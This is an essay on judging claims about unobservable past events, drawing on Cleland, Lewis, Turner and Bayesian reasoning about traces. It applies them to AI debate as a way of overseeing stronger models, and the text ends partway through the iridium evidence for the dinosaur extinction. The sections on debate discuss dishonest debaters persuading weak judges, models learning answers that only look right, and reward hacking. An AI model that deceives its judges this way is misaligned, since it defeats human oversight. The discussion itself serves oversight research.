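# Judging claims about unobservable facts: converging evidence in the historical sciences and in AI debate

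## Facts nobody can observe, and debates about them

The question of what ended the age of the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago has a definite answer, but nobody can look it up because no one was there to see what happened. Geologists and paleontologists work on such questions from traces, which are present effects of past events, such as a mineral layer, a fossil, or the chemistry of a grain of rock. Philosophers group these fields with archaeology and parts of astronomy as the historical sciences.

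People who supervise advanced AI systems may likewise have to judge claims they cannot check, made by systems that know more than they do. One proposed remedy is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Like the geologist, the judge cannot observe the fact but may be able to examine some of the evidence. If circumstantial evidence can settle what happened to the dinosaurs, perhaps it can also let an honest debater beat a dishonest one. This is an argument by analogy, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

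Historical science and AI debate both assume that there is a fact to be right about. John Huss, in a chapter of Morgan, Hajek and Berry's *Matters of Time* (2022), compares the fossil record with a novel. A novelist can leave the order of events open, in which case no true order exists. Paleontologists presume that the history of life happened in a particular order, whether or not anyone ever works it out. They can also look for more evidence, which the reader of a finished novel mostly can't.

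### Gee's objection

Some scientists doubt that work of this kind tests anything. Henry Gee, a paleontologist by training and an editor at *Nature*, wrote in the 1999 book *In Search of Deep Time* that such claims "can never be tested by experiment, and so they are unscientific". The philosopher Cleland (2001) quotes this line in *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* and takes it to cover every hypothesis about the remote past.

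Gee's own target was probably narrower. Korthof (2000), reviewing the book in *A Revolution in Palaeontology*, writes that Gee was attacking stories about which fossil species descended from which, and defending cladistics, a method that sorts organisms into branching trees by the new features they share. Gee illustrates the method with two pet cats and their owner. A tree that pairs the cats is the better hypothesis because it requires catlike features to evolve only once, whereas a tree that pairs one cat with the owner requires them to evolve twice. Gee is comparing rival claims about ancestry by asking which one needs fewer evolutionary changes to explain present animals. This involves no experiment, so the sweeping version of the objection would seem to rule out cladistics too.

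Many people hold the sweeping version, so it still deserves an answer. Cleland first replies that experiments are less conclusive than people tend to think. Any experiment relies on assumptions about equipment and conditions, and when a prediction fails, one of those may be wrong rather than the theory. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, dropped the assumption that no planet lay beyond Uranus, and discovered Neptune.

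Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, adds a case where experimenters could not resolve a puzzling result. In 1976 the Viking landers fed radioactively labeled nutrients to Martian soil to test whether it contained microbes. The soil gave off labeled carbon dioxide, as soil with microbes would. Heating a sample to 160°C for three hours stopped the reaction, which also pointed to life. But a second dose of nutrients produced no new burst of gas. Nobody had expected this combination of results, and the follow-up experiments that might have explained it could not be run. Most scientists came to favor a chemical explanation, while two of the original investigators continued to maintain that they had found life.

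According to Cleland, historical scientists instead propose several rival hypotheses about one past event and look for traces that fit one better than the others. Before 1980, the proposed causes of the dinosaurs' extinction included disease, climate change, volcanism and a meteorite impact. Traces in the rock moved opinion towards the impact.

This is a good reply to the claim that nothing about the past is testable. But it does not show that the traces are always there when someone needs them, and a more modest form of Gee's worry survives. Currie and Sterelny's *In defence of story-telling* rejects Gee's general skepticism but grants that Gee has probably spotted a real danger: people like stories, and slide easily from finding one attractive to believing it. The danger is presumably greater when the storyteller is a debater whose reward depends on being believed.

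### Weighing a trace

"Fits better" can be made precise with Bayes' rule, a standard result of probability theory. For two rival hypotheses its handiest form is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the rival is true.

Suppose someone wakes up and wonders whether it rained overnight. At that time of year it rains one night in five, so the odds of rain start at 1 to 4. The lawn is wet. Rain leaves the lawn wet 90% of the time, but dew does the same after 45% of dry nights. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 45 = 2, so the odds rise to 1 to 2, and the chance that it rained goes from 20% to 33%.

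Suppose instead that the sleeper never looks at the lawn but finds water in a wheelbarrow that stood empty in the open the evening before. The barrow has water in it after 80% of rainy nights but only 2% of dry ones, when someone might have splashed it with a hose. The likelihood ratio is therefore 40, which raises the odds of rain from 1:4 to 10:1, or a 91% chance.

The full barrow is much better evidence than the wet lawn, even though rain is slightly less likely to fill the barrow than to wet the lawn, because the rival hypothesis explains the full barrow so poorly. Even a hypothesis that explains every trace very well gains no support from them if its rival explains them equally well.

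The rule has two limits outside the garden example. The sleeper could get those percentages by counting nights, but nobody can count mass extinctions that way. The probabilities have to come from background theory about how events leave traces, which is why Currie and Sterelny describe the significance of a trace as itself an inference. The rule also compares only the hypotheses being considered. If the true explanation isn't among them, a large ratio shows only which wrong explanation fits the evidence better.

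### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss), and each system is trained to maximize its own chance of winning, typically by playing against copies of itself.

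Their example is where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The argument narrows until it reaches a point that the judge can decide without surveying every fact about both places.

Debate then depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim, and they treat it as an empirical question to be settled for each setting. OpenAI's post introducing the proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), illustrates the idea with a game for people. Two debaters can see a photograph that the judge can't. Alice says truthfully that it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Either may lie about anything, except that each can reveal one pixel, which is guaranteed to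 be genuine. Alice says that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its center. Bob can't admit to an eye there, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that there would then be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle too. Bob now has to invent another explanation that agrees with everything said so far, while Alice only has to look at the picture. When Bob runs out of plausible replies, Alice reveals the disputed pixel and wins.

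It is unsettled whether this carries over to capable AI systems and serious questions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. One of its four main claims is that a system which does well at debate is mostly honest, and the paper says the argument for this claim depends on research still to be done. Developers have meanwhile begun to use debate as a training signal, as in the 2026 paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback).

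To find out whether the opponent contributes anything, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual baseline, consultancy, in which one expert argues for one answer and the judge asks questions before deciding. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and they double the consultant's length limits so that the judge gets as much argument and quotation per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst-case version of ordinary training from human feedback, where people reward the answers that look right to them and a model may learn to give answers that only look right.

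The choice of baseline affects how good debate looks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the consultancy baseline is artificially weak when the consultant must defend an answer it would never have endorsed. They instead use open consultancy, in which the system argues for the answer it came up with.

### The honest advantage

The quantity of interest in a debate is the honest advantage: how much more often a debater wins when defending the true answer than an equally able debater does when defending a false one. If two copies of one model debate a hundred questions and the copy with the true answer wins 70, the other copy wins 30, and the honest advantage is 40 percentage points. With two answers and evenly matched debaters,

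honest advantage = 2 × judge accuracy − 1

A value of zero means the judge does no better than a coin toss, and a negative value means lying gives a debater the advantage. The debaters must be equally able because a fluent liar can beat a clumsy truth-teller, and that result would mostly reflect fluency.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, measure nearly the same thing on another scale. They give each model two Elo ratings, as in chess, one for debates in which it defends correct answers and one for debates in which it defends incorrect ones. The gap between the two ratings measures how much defending the correct answer helps the model. When a model debates a copy of itself, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 that the copy defending the correct answer wins, and a gap of 100 points means it wins about 64 debates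 in 100. Their models did show such an advantage, but Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, describe the overall results of debate experiments as mixed.

Honest debaters may win more often because the true answer has better evidence behind it, or because debaters are poor liars. The win rate alone doesn't separate these causes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models argue more persuasively for positions they already hold. If the advantage comes from poor lying, it could shrink as models get better at arguing for any position. It is more likely to last if it comes from evidence, provided that the judge can tell good evidence from bad.

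### What the judge can check

How well the judge can tell what is true depends on which parts of the evidence the judge can check. In the rain example, a judge in another city has to decide whether it rained in a certain village on a certain night. Both debaters were there, and one of them is lying. The judge cannot observe that night, whatever evidence the debaters produce.

In the easiest situation, the judge can check both the trace and the inference from it. The honest debater produces a photograph of the wheelbarrow, and the judge can reliably confirm that it is genuine and knows as well as anyone what fills wheelbarrows. The judge can then estimate both probabilities roughly without help and arrive at a ratio of around 40. But the judge still has to do the checking. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only in pairings where the critic was better than the judge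 at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize.

Sometimes the judge can check only the trace. Suppose the honest debater produces the data file from a soil sensor. The judge can confirm that nobody has altered it, but doesn't know what the curve would have looked like after a dry night. One debater puts the likelihood ratio at 40 and the other at 1. Laypeople are in this position with much of geology. Cleland mentions the case for life on Earth 3.8 billion years ago, which rests on carbon isotope ratios in grains of rock about a hundredth of a millimeter across. A judge could pay a second laboratory to repeat the measurement, but would still depend on specialists to judge whether life best explains the result.

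These two situations are hard to separate in practice. Michael and colleagues had debaters argue about a short story that the judge had not read, and their software verified that short quotations matched the text word for word. The judge could rely on the quoted words and interpret them as an ordinary reader would. But a sentence's meaning may depend on pages that neither debater chose to show.

In the worst situation, the judge can check neither the evidence nor the inferences drawn from it. The honest debater says that there was water in the barrow, and the liar says that it was dry. The judge now has only their statements as evidence. A debater whose job is to argue for rain will report water whether or not it rained, so that statement is equally probable either way. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and by Bayes' rule the odds of rain stay at 1 to 4. Irving and colleagues give the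 limiting case, in which two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads because nobody ever reveals the coin. A liar may still slip and contradict an earlier statement, but a judge who can catch the contradiction can check at least one inference and so is no longer in the worst situation.

So a trace that strongly favors the truth helps the honest debater only if the judge can see how strong it is and the other side has nothing that looks similarly strong. When is circumstantial evidence strong enough to give the honest side an advantage under those conditions?

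## Why past events leave many traces, and when the traces are lost

Whether an honest debater will usually have good evidence about a past event depends on how many traces events leave and how long those traces last. One well-known argument in philosophy implies that events leave far more traces than anyone needs as evidence.

### Lewis's thesis

The argument comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who was working on a different problem. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) asked why people believe that if something had gone differently yesterday, today would be different but last week would not. In his main example, Richard Nixon never presses the button that would start a nuclear war. Suppose he had pressed it, but the signal had failed in the wire. There would have been no war, but Nixon's fingerprint would be on the button, a tape would hold the sound of the click,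 the wire would be slightly warmer, and light carrying an image of his finger would be travelling out of the window into space. Stopping Nixon beforehand would take only one small change, but making everything exactly as if nobody had touched the button would mean removing every one of these effects. Each would need its own method, since taking a pulse of current out of a wire is a different task from rearranging the magnetic grains on a tape.

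Lewis explains the difference by counting determinants. A determinant of a fact at a given time is a set of conditions at that time that are together sufficient for the fact, given the laws of nature, and none of which could be left out. If the laws are deterministic, every fact has at least one determinant at every moment, earlier or later. A fact is overdetermined if it has two or more essentially different determinants at the same moment.

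Lewis suggests that later conditions overdetermine earlier facts nearly all the time. On his view, an event leaves a very large number of sets of traces that have no members in common, and each set, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the event happened. He calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination, because earlier conditions overdetermine a later fact only occasionally, as when two bullets pierce someone's heart at once.

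For example, when a stone drops into a pond, any short stretch of ripple is enough to work out where the stone went in, and there are countless such stretches. The reverse process, in which ripples start at the banks and close in on a point, would obey the same physical laws, but nobody ever sees it.

Lewis presented the thesis as plausible but did not try to prove it. It is a claim about how our world happens to be and may fail in remote parts of space and time. A universe containing a single atom would not have this asymmetry.

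### Volcanoes and perfect crimes

Cleland used the thesis in 2001 to complete the reply to Gee. An erupting volcano throws out ash, pumice, basalt and gas, and a geologist could infer the eruption from any one of an enormous number of small samples of this material. Cleland (2011), in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, adds that this helps explain how geologists can be confident of an eruption 2.1 million years ago in what is now Yellowstone National Park.

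For the same reason, it is much harder to erase every trace of a crime than to not commit it. As Cleland (2002) points out, the criminal has to deal separately with footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin, disturbed dust and escaping light. Removing one footprint or fingerprint leaves all the other traces in place.

If this is right, historical scientists do not need to find one particular trace. Many different traces could favor one hypothesis over its rivals, so it makes sense to keep looking. Cleland concludes that their methods are no worse than those of experimenters, since each group uses the kind of evidence available for its questions.

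The thesis also implies that a failed search for traces is some evidence against the proposed event. In 1996 a NASA team proposed that microbes had once lived in a meteorite from Mars, citing tiny magnetic crystals that no known lifeless process produces. Cleland argues that if microbes had lived there, we would expect other traces equally hard to explain without life. Researchers with very good equipment looked for such traces and didn't find them.

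Failing to find a further trace is stronger evidence against an event when the search was more likely to find one if the event had happened. Suppose investigators would find a trace 90% of the time if the event had happened, and never if it hadn't. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 (10% divided by 100%), which is strong evidence against the event. If they would have found a trace only 10% of the time, the ratio is 0.9, and finding nothing is only very weak evidence.

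### The physics underneath

Cleland attributes the asymmetry to two physical causes. One is the second law of thermodynamics, under which physical systems tend to become less ordered. Volcanoes, for example, never take back their debris and restore the landscape. The other is that waves spread outwards from their source, carrying an event's effects over an ever wider area.

Philosophers disagree about how these two are related, and Lewis admitted that he didn't know how the thesis connected with entropy, the measure of disorder in the second law. Some philosophers trace both to the conditions in which the universe began. Huw Price has argued that both hold only at the scale of everyday objects. Cleland replies that the objects scientists dig up and examine are at that scale, so the dispute doesn't matter for the practice of science.

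Cleland also says that the overwhelming evidence for the second law and for the spreading of waves is overwhelming evidence for the asymmetry of overdetermination. That seems too quick. The second law explains why a broken window doesn't mend itself, but it doesn't follow that a handful of shards is enough to show what broke it. The same law also explains why traces are lost, as when the names on gravestones wear away.

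*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Adam Elga, 2001) describes a more serious problem. In Elga's example, a woman called Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 the egg has cooked. Elga imagines taking the exact state of the world at 8:05, shifting a few molecules in the pan very slightly, and calculating what must have happened earlier to produce the altered state.

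Without the shift, running the laws of motion backwards is like playing a film in reverse. The egg uncooks, and vibrations in the pan and the air converge on it and push it back up into its shell. This requires extremely precise coordination among a vast number of molecules. With the shift, the displaced molecules knock their neighbors off course, those disturb others, and the converging waves never form, so the egg stays in the pan. At earlier times it is cooler, and at much earlier times it is rotten.

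Played forwards, this is a history in which a puddle of rotten slime slowly turns fresh, warms up, and at 8:05 looks exactly like an egg that Gretta has just cooked. Gretta remembers cracking the egg, and a neighbor's video shows her doing it, but she never cracked or cooked it. Even so, nothing in this history breaks the basic laws of motion.

The memory, the video and the egg are the same in both histories, and only a few molecules in the pan differ. So the laws L and the traces T1 do not guarantee the event E, and neither do L and T2. Elga concludes that apparent traces of an event, even together with the absence of any sign of fakery, fall far short of entailing it.

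People rightly reject the slime history, which requires what looks like an improbable coordination among molecules. But it is surprisingly hard to explain why it is improbable. Of all the microscopic arrangements that would look like a cooked egg in a pan, only a tiny fraction have a cracked egg in their past. If every arrangement were equally likely, the slime history would be more likely. To rule it out, we have to assume that the universe began in a highly ordered state. Traces are therefore good evidence of the past only if we assume this ordered beginning as well as the laws of physics.

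Jeffrey Dunn defends Lewis's account of what would have happened if things had gone differently by counting the second law of thermodynamics as a law of a special science (roughly, any science other than fundamental physics) and giving such laws weight when comparing possible histories. A history in which slime turns into a fresh egg then ranks low. Adding the second law to L might also repair the overdetermination thesis, but the law is usually understood as statistical, so the traces would still make the event only very probable, not certain.

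High probability would be good enough for science, and Cleland had already allowed for it in 2001, writing that a small collection of traces might not guarantee an event but would give it "at least high probability". In 2002, Cleland makes the weaker claim that a small collection is enough to "substantially increase the probability" of the event. An event can become substantially more probable and still be unlikely, as overnight rain was in the wet lawn example. The defense of historical science needs the stronger claim to hold in at least a good share of cases. Cleland leaves it to others to work out a probabilistic version, so how often the stronger claim holds remains open.

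### Turner's reply

In *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, Derek Turner (2005) argues that even if Lewis's thesis is true, Cleland's conclusion doesn't follow from it. The thesis requires only that an event's traces exist, not that anyone can find and understand them. The traces may determine what happened many times over even if nobody can work it out from them. Lewis acknowledged this, describing most traces as so minute, dispersed or complicated that "no human detective could ever read them".

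Cleland's example of a window broken by a baseball can also show how traces may still exist but be impractical to recover. On the day, the ball and the glass on the bedroom floor leave little doubt about what happened. Then the householder throws out the glass, gives the ball back and has a new pane fitted. A year later, someone asks whether a ball or a bird broke the old one. By then the shards are in a landfill, and the light that left the scene is about a light-year away. In principle these traces may still settle the question, but nobody is going to collect them.

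One broom removed hundreds of traces in a few minutes. The criminal had to treat each trace separately, as anyone must who wants to remove them all, but leaving no readable traces is easier. Suppose an event leaves 50 readable traces, each with a 90% chance of vanishing by now. If they vanish independently, the chance of losing all 50 is 0.9^50, or about half a percent. If a single process removes either all of them or none, the chance is 90%. Geological processes can also remove many traces together. Cleland notes that the ocean floor eventually sinks back into the Earth's mantle, taking any crater in it along.

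*A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs* (Turner 2015) also draws on the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, who described processes that destroy information about their own past, and retells his example of a ball released at the rim of a bowl. The ball rolls about and comes to rest at the bottom. It would have ended up there from any starting point, so its final position is equally likely under any two hypotheses about where it started, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Friction will have warmed the bowl very slightly along the ball's path, so a determinant of the kind Lewis had in mind may still exist, but nobody could use it.

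Traces can also be lost gradually. Sober and Mike Steel, whose 2014 work Turner summarizes, applied a theorem about processes whose next state depends only on the present one. If such a process can, after enough steps, get from any state to any other, information about its starting point decays exponentially.

To see what this does to a piece of evidence, imagine a line of birds that is always either black or red, with a 10% chance of switching in each million years. The living birds are black. The likelihood ratio in favor of a black ancestor n million years ago is

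(1 + 0.8^n) / (1 − 0.8^n)

For an ancestor one million years back, this is 9. At five million years it is about 2, at ten million about 1.2, and at twenty million about 1.02, by which point the living birds provide almost no evidence. Researchers have to check case by case whether any real evolutionary process meets the two conditions.

When the readable evidence is gone, the result may be what Turner calls local underdetermination, in which the evidence cannot decide between two particular rivals. "Local" sets it apart from blanket doubts, such as whether God created the universe five minutes ago with all its apparent traces in place. Turner lists four conditions:

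1. The two hypotheses are genuine rivals and cannot both be true.
2. All the evidence now available supports them equally well.
3. As far as anyone can tell, neither is better in other respects, such as simplicity or explanatory power.
4. Background theories give some reason to think that no evidence will ever separate them.

A case that meets only the first three conditions could just be an unfinished investigation. The fourth condition relies on theories about how fossils form and rocks change, which scientists use to infer which traces are lost over time as well as which survive.

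Turner claimed more broadly that such ties are more common in historical science than in experimental science, so historical science is worse off in at least this respect. This is partly because experimenters can often make new evidence. Physicists can't see subatomic particles, but they can act on them in an accelerator. Turner (2013) points out in *Historical geology* that nobody can intervene in the past.

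### Degraded or destroyed?

Cleland answered in 2011 that Turner and Sober had failed to distinguish processes that destroy information from processes that only degrade it. Better instruments can recover degraded information. Meteor craters slowly fill in until nothing shows at the surface, but geologists can now find them underground. The crater usually linked to the end of the dinosaurs lies under a kilometer of younger rock, and surveyors identified it from a circular pattern in the local pull of gravity. Paleontologists have inferred the sex of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* from its leg bone, which resembles those of modern female birds in structure and chemistry.

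Such examples show that scientists have often given up too early. They give weaker support to the general conclusion that historical scientists can never rule out finding decisive evidence for any hypothesis about the past. Decisive evidence might turn up for almost any hypothesis, but that doesn't make it likely. The possibility also doesn't help a judge who has to decide now. If the available evidence is evenly balanced, the honest debater has no advantage, even if new instruments might later break the tie.

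### The colors of the dinosaurs

Turner's test case was the color of dinosaurs. Paleontologists could tell a good deal about dinosaurs' shape and size, but the evidence of their color seemed to be permanently lost, and artists painted them however they liked. Turner predicted that scientists would probably never find out what colors they were.

Lius's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* describes how, at about the time of this prediction, Jakob Vinther, then a graduate student at Yale, was examining fossil squid ink under a microscope. He saw tiny dark balls that looked the same in fresh ink and in ink hundreds of millions of years old. They seemed to be melanosomes, the cell structures that hold the pigment melanin. In living birds, sausage-shaped melanosomes mostly hold black pigment and round ones mostly hold reddish pigment. If melanosomes survived in fossil feathers,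 their shapes might reveal the feathers' color.

Vinther then found sausage-shaped structures in the feathers of a fossil bird. His supervisor, Derek Briggs, was unimpressed at first. According to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, Briggs and others had been seeing these structures in fossil feathers and hair for decades but had mistaken the surviving traces for bacteria.

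To determine whether the structures were pigment or bacteria, Vinther and Briggs examined a fossil feather about a hundred million years old that still showed dark and light bands. The structures lined the dark bands and were absent from the light ones. We would expect this pattern from melanosomes, but bacteria feeding on a dead feather would probably have grown on both dark and light bands.

In 2010, two teams published color reconstructions of dinosaurs within a week of each other. One concluded that *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes along its tail. The other, Vinther's team, sampled 29 feathers from different parts of a small winged dinosaur called *Anchiornis* and compared their melanosomes with those of living birds. The team reconstructed a mostly gray animal with black-and-white wings and a reddish-brown crest.

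Lius reports that Mary Schweitzer, a paleontologist at North Carolina State University, disputed the method, arguing that melanosomes and microbes look too similar to tell apart without chemical tests. Vinther answered by measuring melanosomes from hundreds of animals and showing that the bacteria in Schweitzer's study were much larger. Maria McNamara, a paleontologist at University College Cork, put modern feathers under heat and pressure to imitate fossilization. The melanosomes survived, but their shape changed. This supports the claim that the fossil structures are melanosomes, but makes their exact proportions a less reliable guide to color.

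McNamara also objects that the method was right only 62% of the time in a 2019 test, when scientists normally ask for 95% confidence. But the 95% standard limits how often chance alone would produce a false positive, while 62% is how often the method picked the right color from several. A method with that accuracy can still provide useful evidence, depending on which colors it confuses. Vinther says it does well with black and reddish-brown but badly with others, such as gray and some shades of blue.

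Color may also be easier to infer from feathers than from skin. Turner notes that many dinosaurs probably had no feathers, and that some researchers doubt whether melanosomes in reptile skin vary enough in shape to reveal color. Researchers have made some progress since. Science News Explores' *Speckled dino spurs debate about ancient animals' colors* describes Vinther's picture of a plant-eater called *Psittacosaurus*, with freckles, a dark back and a light belly. Melanin isn't the only source of color in animals, and Nautilus reports that McNamara's team found other color-producing structures in the skin of a 10-million-year-old snake.

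### When to call a question closed

Turner returned to the subject in 2015 and called the prediction "a bad epistemic bet against science", but did not side with Cleland. A few unsolved cases or one solved case can't show how much of the past is knowable. How much information survives differs from one kind of fact to another and has to be studied empirically, and Turner now thinks philosophers should resist general arguments for optimism or pessimism.

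This seems right, and it counts against both sides of the earlier dispute. Lewis's thesis is no reason to expect that the trace someone needs is still readable, nor is the existence of information-destroying processes a reason to assume that one of them has removed it. Answering a particular question requires finding out what traces the event would have left and what has happened to them since.

Turner also maintains that dinosaur color really was a case of local underdetermination before 2008. The fourth condition requires only some reason to think that the tie will last, and theories of fossilization provided one until they changed. On this view, a judgment that the evidence can't settle a question depends on what people know at the time, so it can be correct when it is made and obsolete a few years later.

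Turner thinks it would be too cautious never to declare a question closed, since there is presumably a great deal about the past that nobody will ever know, but finds it hard to come up with a better policy. A policy of closing a question only when a known process has destroyed the evidence, and never merely because nobody has thought of a way to get at it, could still close some questions too early. Before 2008, for example, most paleontologists would probably have said that fossilization had destroyed the evidence of dinosaurs' colors.

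Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, describes philosophers' debate as focused on how much information geological time destroys and how well scientists can make up for the loss. The feathers suggest that old collections matter too. Paleontologists have known of fossil feathers since 1861, but for much of that time they had not thought to look for pigment.

### Which facts the thesis covers

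The asymmetry of overdetermination concerns particular past events, such as one eruption or one broken window. It is much less useful for judging other kinds of disputed claims.

Predictions don't have the same advantage. *Differences in the methodology and justification of the field sciences* (Cleland, 2012) points out that the present contains records of the past but none of the future. It is therefore easier to establish that a volcano erupted two million years ago than to predict whether Vesuvius will erupt soon. Even in a deterministic world, where the present fixes the future, usually only one set of present conditions is enough to determine a future event, and that set is large. A short circuit will burn a house down if there is something flammable nearby and no sprinkler, so someone who knows about the short circuit but not whether there is a sprinkler can't predict whether the house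 will burn down. By contrast, half the shards of a window are enough to establish that it broke.

Some predictions are still very reliable. Astronomers can date eclipses centuries ahead because few things affect the Moon's motion. But that reliability comes from knowing the relevant causes, so a debater who defends a prediction has to show that no important cause is missing. To judge whether an AI system deleted a file last night, there may be logs, backups and error messages to check. Those records can help predict whether it will delete one next month only when combined with a theory of how the system behaves.

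General laws also need separate support, because a law is not an event that leaves traces. Turner gives the example of the Lilliput effect, the tendency of animals to be smaller just after a mass extinction than just before it. No single fossil could establish this pattern, which spans a vast number of specimens, and the argument for it has to address sampling, including whether small animals fossilize differently from large ones. Historical scientists still depend on general claims to interpret traces. For example, they infer the colors of *Anchiornis* using a rule about melanosomes that researchers worked out from living birds, and a judge who doubted the rule could not infer the colors from the fossil. The thesis applies even less to mathematical truths, which have no effects at all.

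Matters of taste fall outside it for another reason. No past event settles whether Bali is a better destination than Alaska, and someone who wants to show that this question has a right answer must first argue about what makes a vacation good. But if the traveler in Irving and colleagues' vacation debate went to Bali last year, whether the trip was happy is a fact about the past, and old messages and photographs would be evidence.

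## How a single trace can decide between rival hypotheses

A surviving trace helps settle a dispute between rival hypotheses only if one gives more reason to expect it than another does. Much of Cleland's work on historical science describes how researchers look for such traces.

### Cleland's procedure

Cleland (2013), in *Common cause explanation and the search for a smoking gun*, divides research in the historical sciences into two stages. Researchers start with traces that seem unlikely to occur together by chance, and propose several hypotheses to explain them. Each hypothesis usually attributes all the traces to a single past event, their common cause. The researchers then look for a smoking gun, which is Cleland's term for a further trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals do.

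One of Cleland's examples is continental drift. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move sideways across the Earth, which explained why the coasts of Africa and South America fit together and why similar rocks and fossils occur on both sides of the Atlantic. The rival theory was that the crust moves only up and down as the planet cools and shrinks. Wegener's theory gave a better common explanation of these traces, but nobody knew what could push a continent sideways, and the dispute went on for decades.

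In 1960 Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Researchers then discovered bands of rock on the Atlantic floor, magnetized in alternating directions and arranged symmetrically on either side of the ridge. The Earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses and cooling lava records its direction, so a spreading sea floor would produce this pattern. If the crust moved only vertically, there would be no reason to expect these bands. Even so, Hess's idea was not widely accepted until a few years later, when the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism.

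Cleland defines a smoking gun relative to the hypotheses being considered and the traces found so far. The magnetic bands favor a spreading sea floor over a shrinking Earth, but researchers could not use them to choose between two theories that both include a spreading sea floor. A trace can also stop being a smoking gun when someone proposes a new hypothesis that explains it equally well.

Turner accepts that much of historical geology fits this description, but points out that some important research in the field does not involve searching for a smoking gun.

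### The arithmetic of a smoking gun

Suppose the probability of finding a trace is 0.3 if hypothesis A is true and 0.001 if its rival B is true. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.001 = 300. If the odds of A against B were 1 to 20, they become 300 to 20, or 15 to 1. Assuming one of the two is true, the probability of A rises from about 5% to about 94%.

Suppose researchers search for the trace and don't find it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.7 / 0.999, or about 0.7, so the odds of A, which was already unlikely, fall from 1:20 to about 1:29.

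This helps to explain why historical scientists can reasonably give successful predictions much more weight than failed ones, as Cleland observes they do. If the trace had only a 30% chance of turning up under A, its absence is only weak evidence against A, but its presence is still very hard to explain under B.

The result depends heavily on the 0.001, the probability that B would produce the trace, which is usually the number people know least about. If B would produce the trace 3% of the time, the ratio falls from 300 to 10, and the odds of A reach only 1 to 2. So someone can accept that the trace exists and still defend B by showing that B was more likely to produce it than people thought.

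Political scientists use a similar idea in process tracing, a method for working out the causes of an event from detailed evidence about a single case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four kinds of test, with examples from a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer. Passing a smoking-gun test can strongly support a hypothesis, but failing one weakens it only slightly. A hypothesis has to pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing adds little support. One suspect in the story carried a heavy stick that could have been the murder weapon. If he had been unarmed, Holmes could have more or less ruled him out, but carrying the stick was only weak evidence of guilt, since many innocent people carried one too.

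The other two kinds are the "straw in the wind" test, which gives weak evidence whatever the result, and the "doubly decisive" test, which gives strong evidence either way. The table gives invented probabilities for each kind. In every row, the odds of A against B start at 1 to 20.

| Test | Chance of trace if A is true | Chance of trace if B is true | Odds of A if found | Odds of A if not found |
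|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 to 13 | 1 to 30 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.5 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Smoking gun | 0.3 | 0.001 | 15 to 1 | 1 to 29 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.001 | 50 to 1 | 1 to 2,000 |

Collier warns against treating these categories as rigid, because the same clue can belong to different ones depending on what the investigator already believes. The suspect with the stick was timid, and the killer had struck a savage blow. An investigator who thinks timid people never attack so violently will treat the suspect's timidity as a failed hoop test and rule him out, while one who thinks they occasionally do will treat it as a straw in the wind.

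### Iridium and shocked quartz

Before 1980, none of the proposed explanations of the end-Cretaceous extinction had strong support, and most paleontologists suspected that nobody would ever know which was right.

Cleland recounts that the discovery that shortened the list was an accident. In many parts of the world, a thin layer of clay separates Cretaceous rocks from those of the next period, the Paleogene. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long this clay took to build up. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteorite dust supplies at a steady rate, so more iridium would mean more time had passed. But the clay held about 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side, too much for any known geological process to explain. Other researchers found excess iridium in the layer around the world, with levels at some North American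 sites 1,000 times the background.

Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the core when the planet formed. Asteroids and comets typically contain more, so a large impact could account for the layer. Volcanologists pointed out that eruptions could too, since they bring up material from the mantle, where iridium is also more plentiful, and enormous eruptions had occurred in India at about the right time. The other explanations couldn't account for the iridium, so researchers focused on these two.

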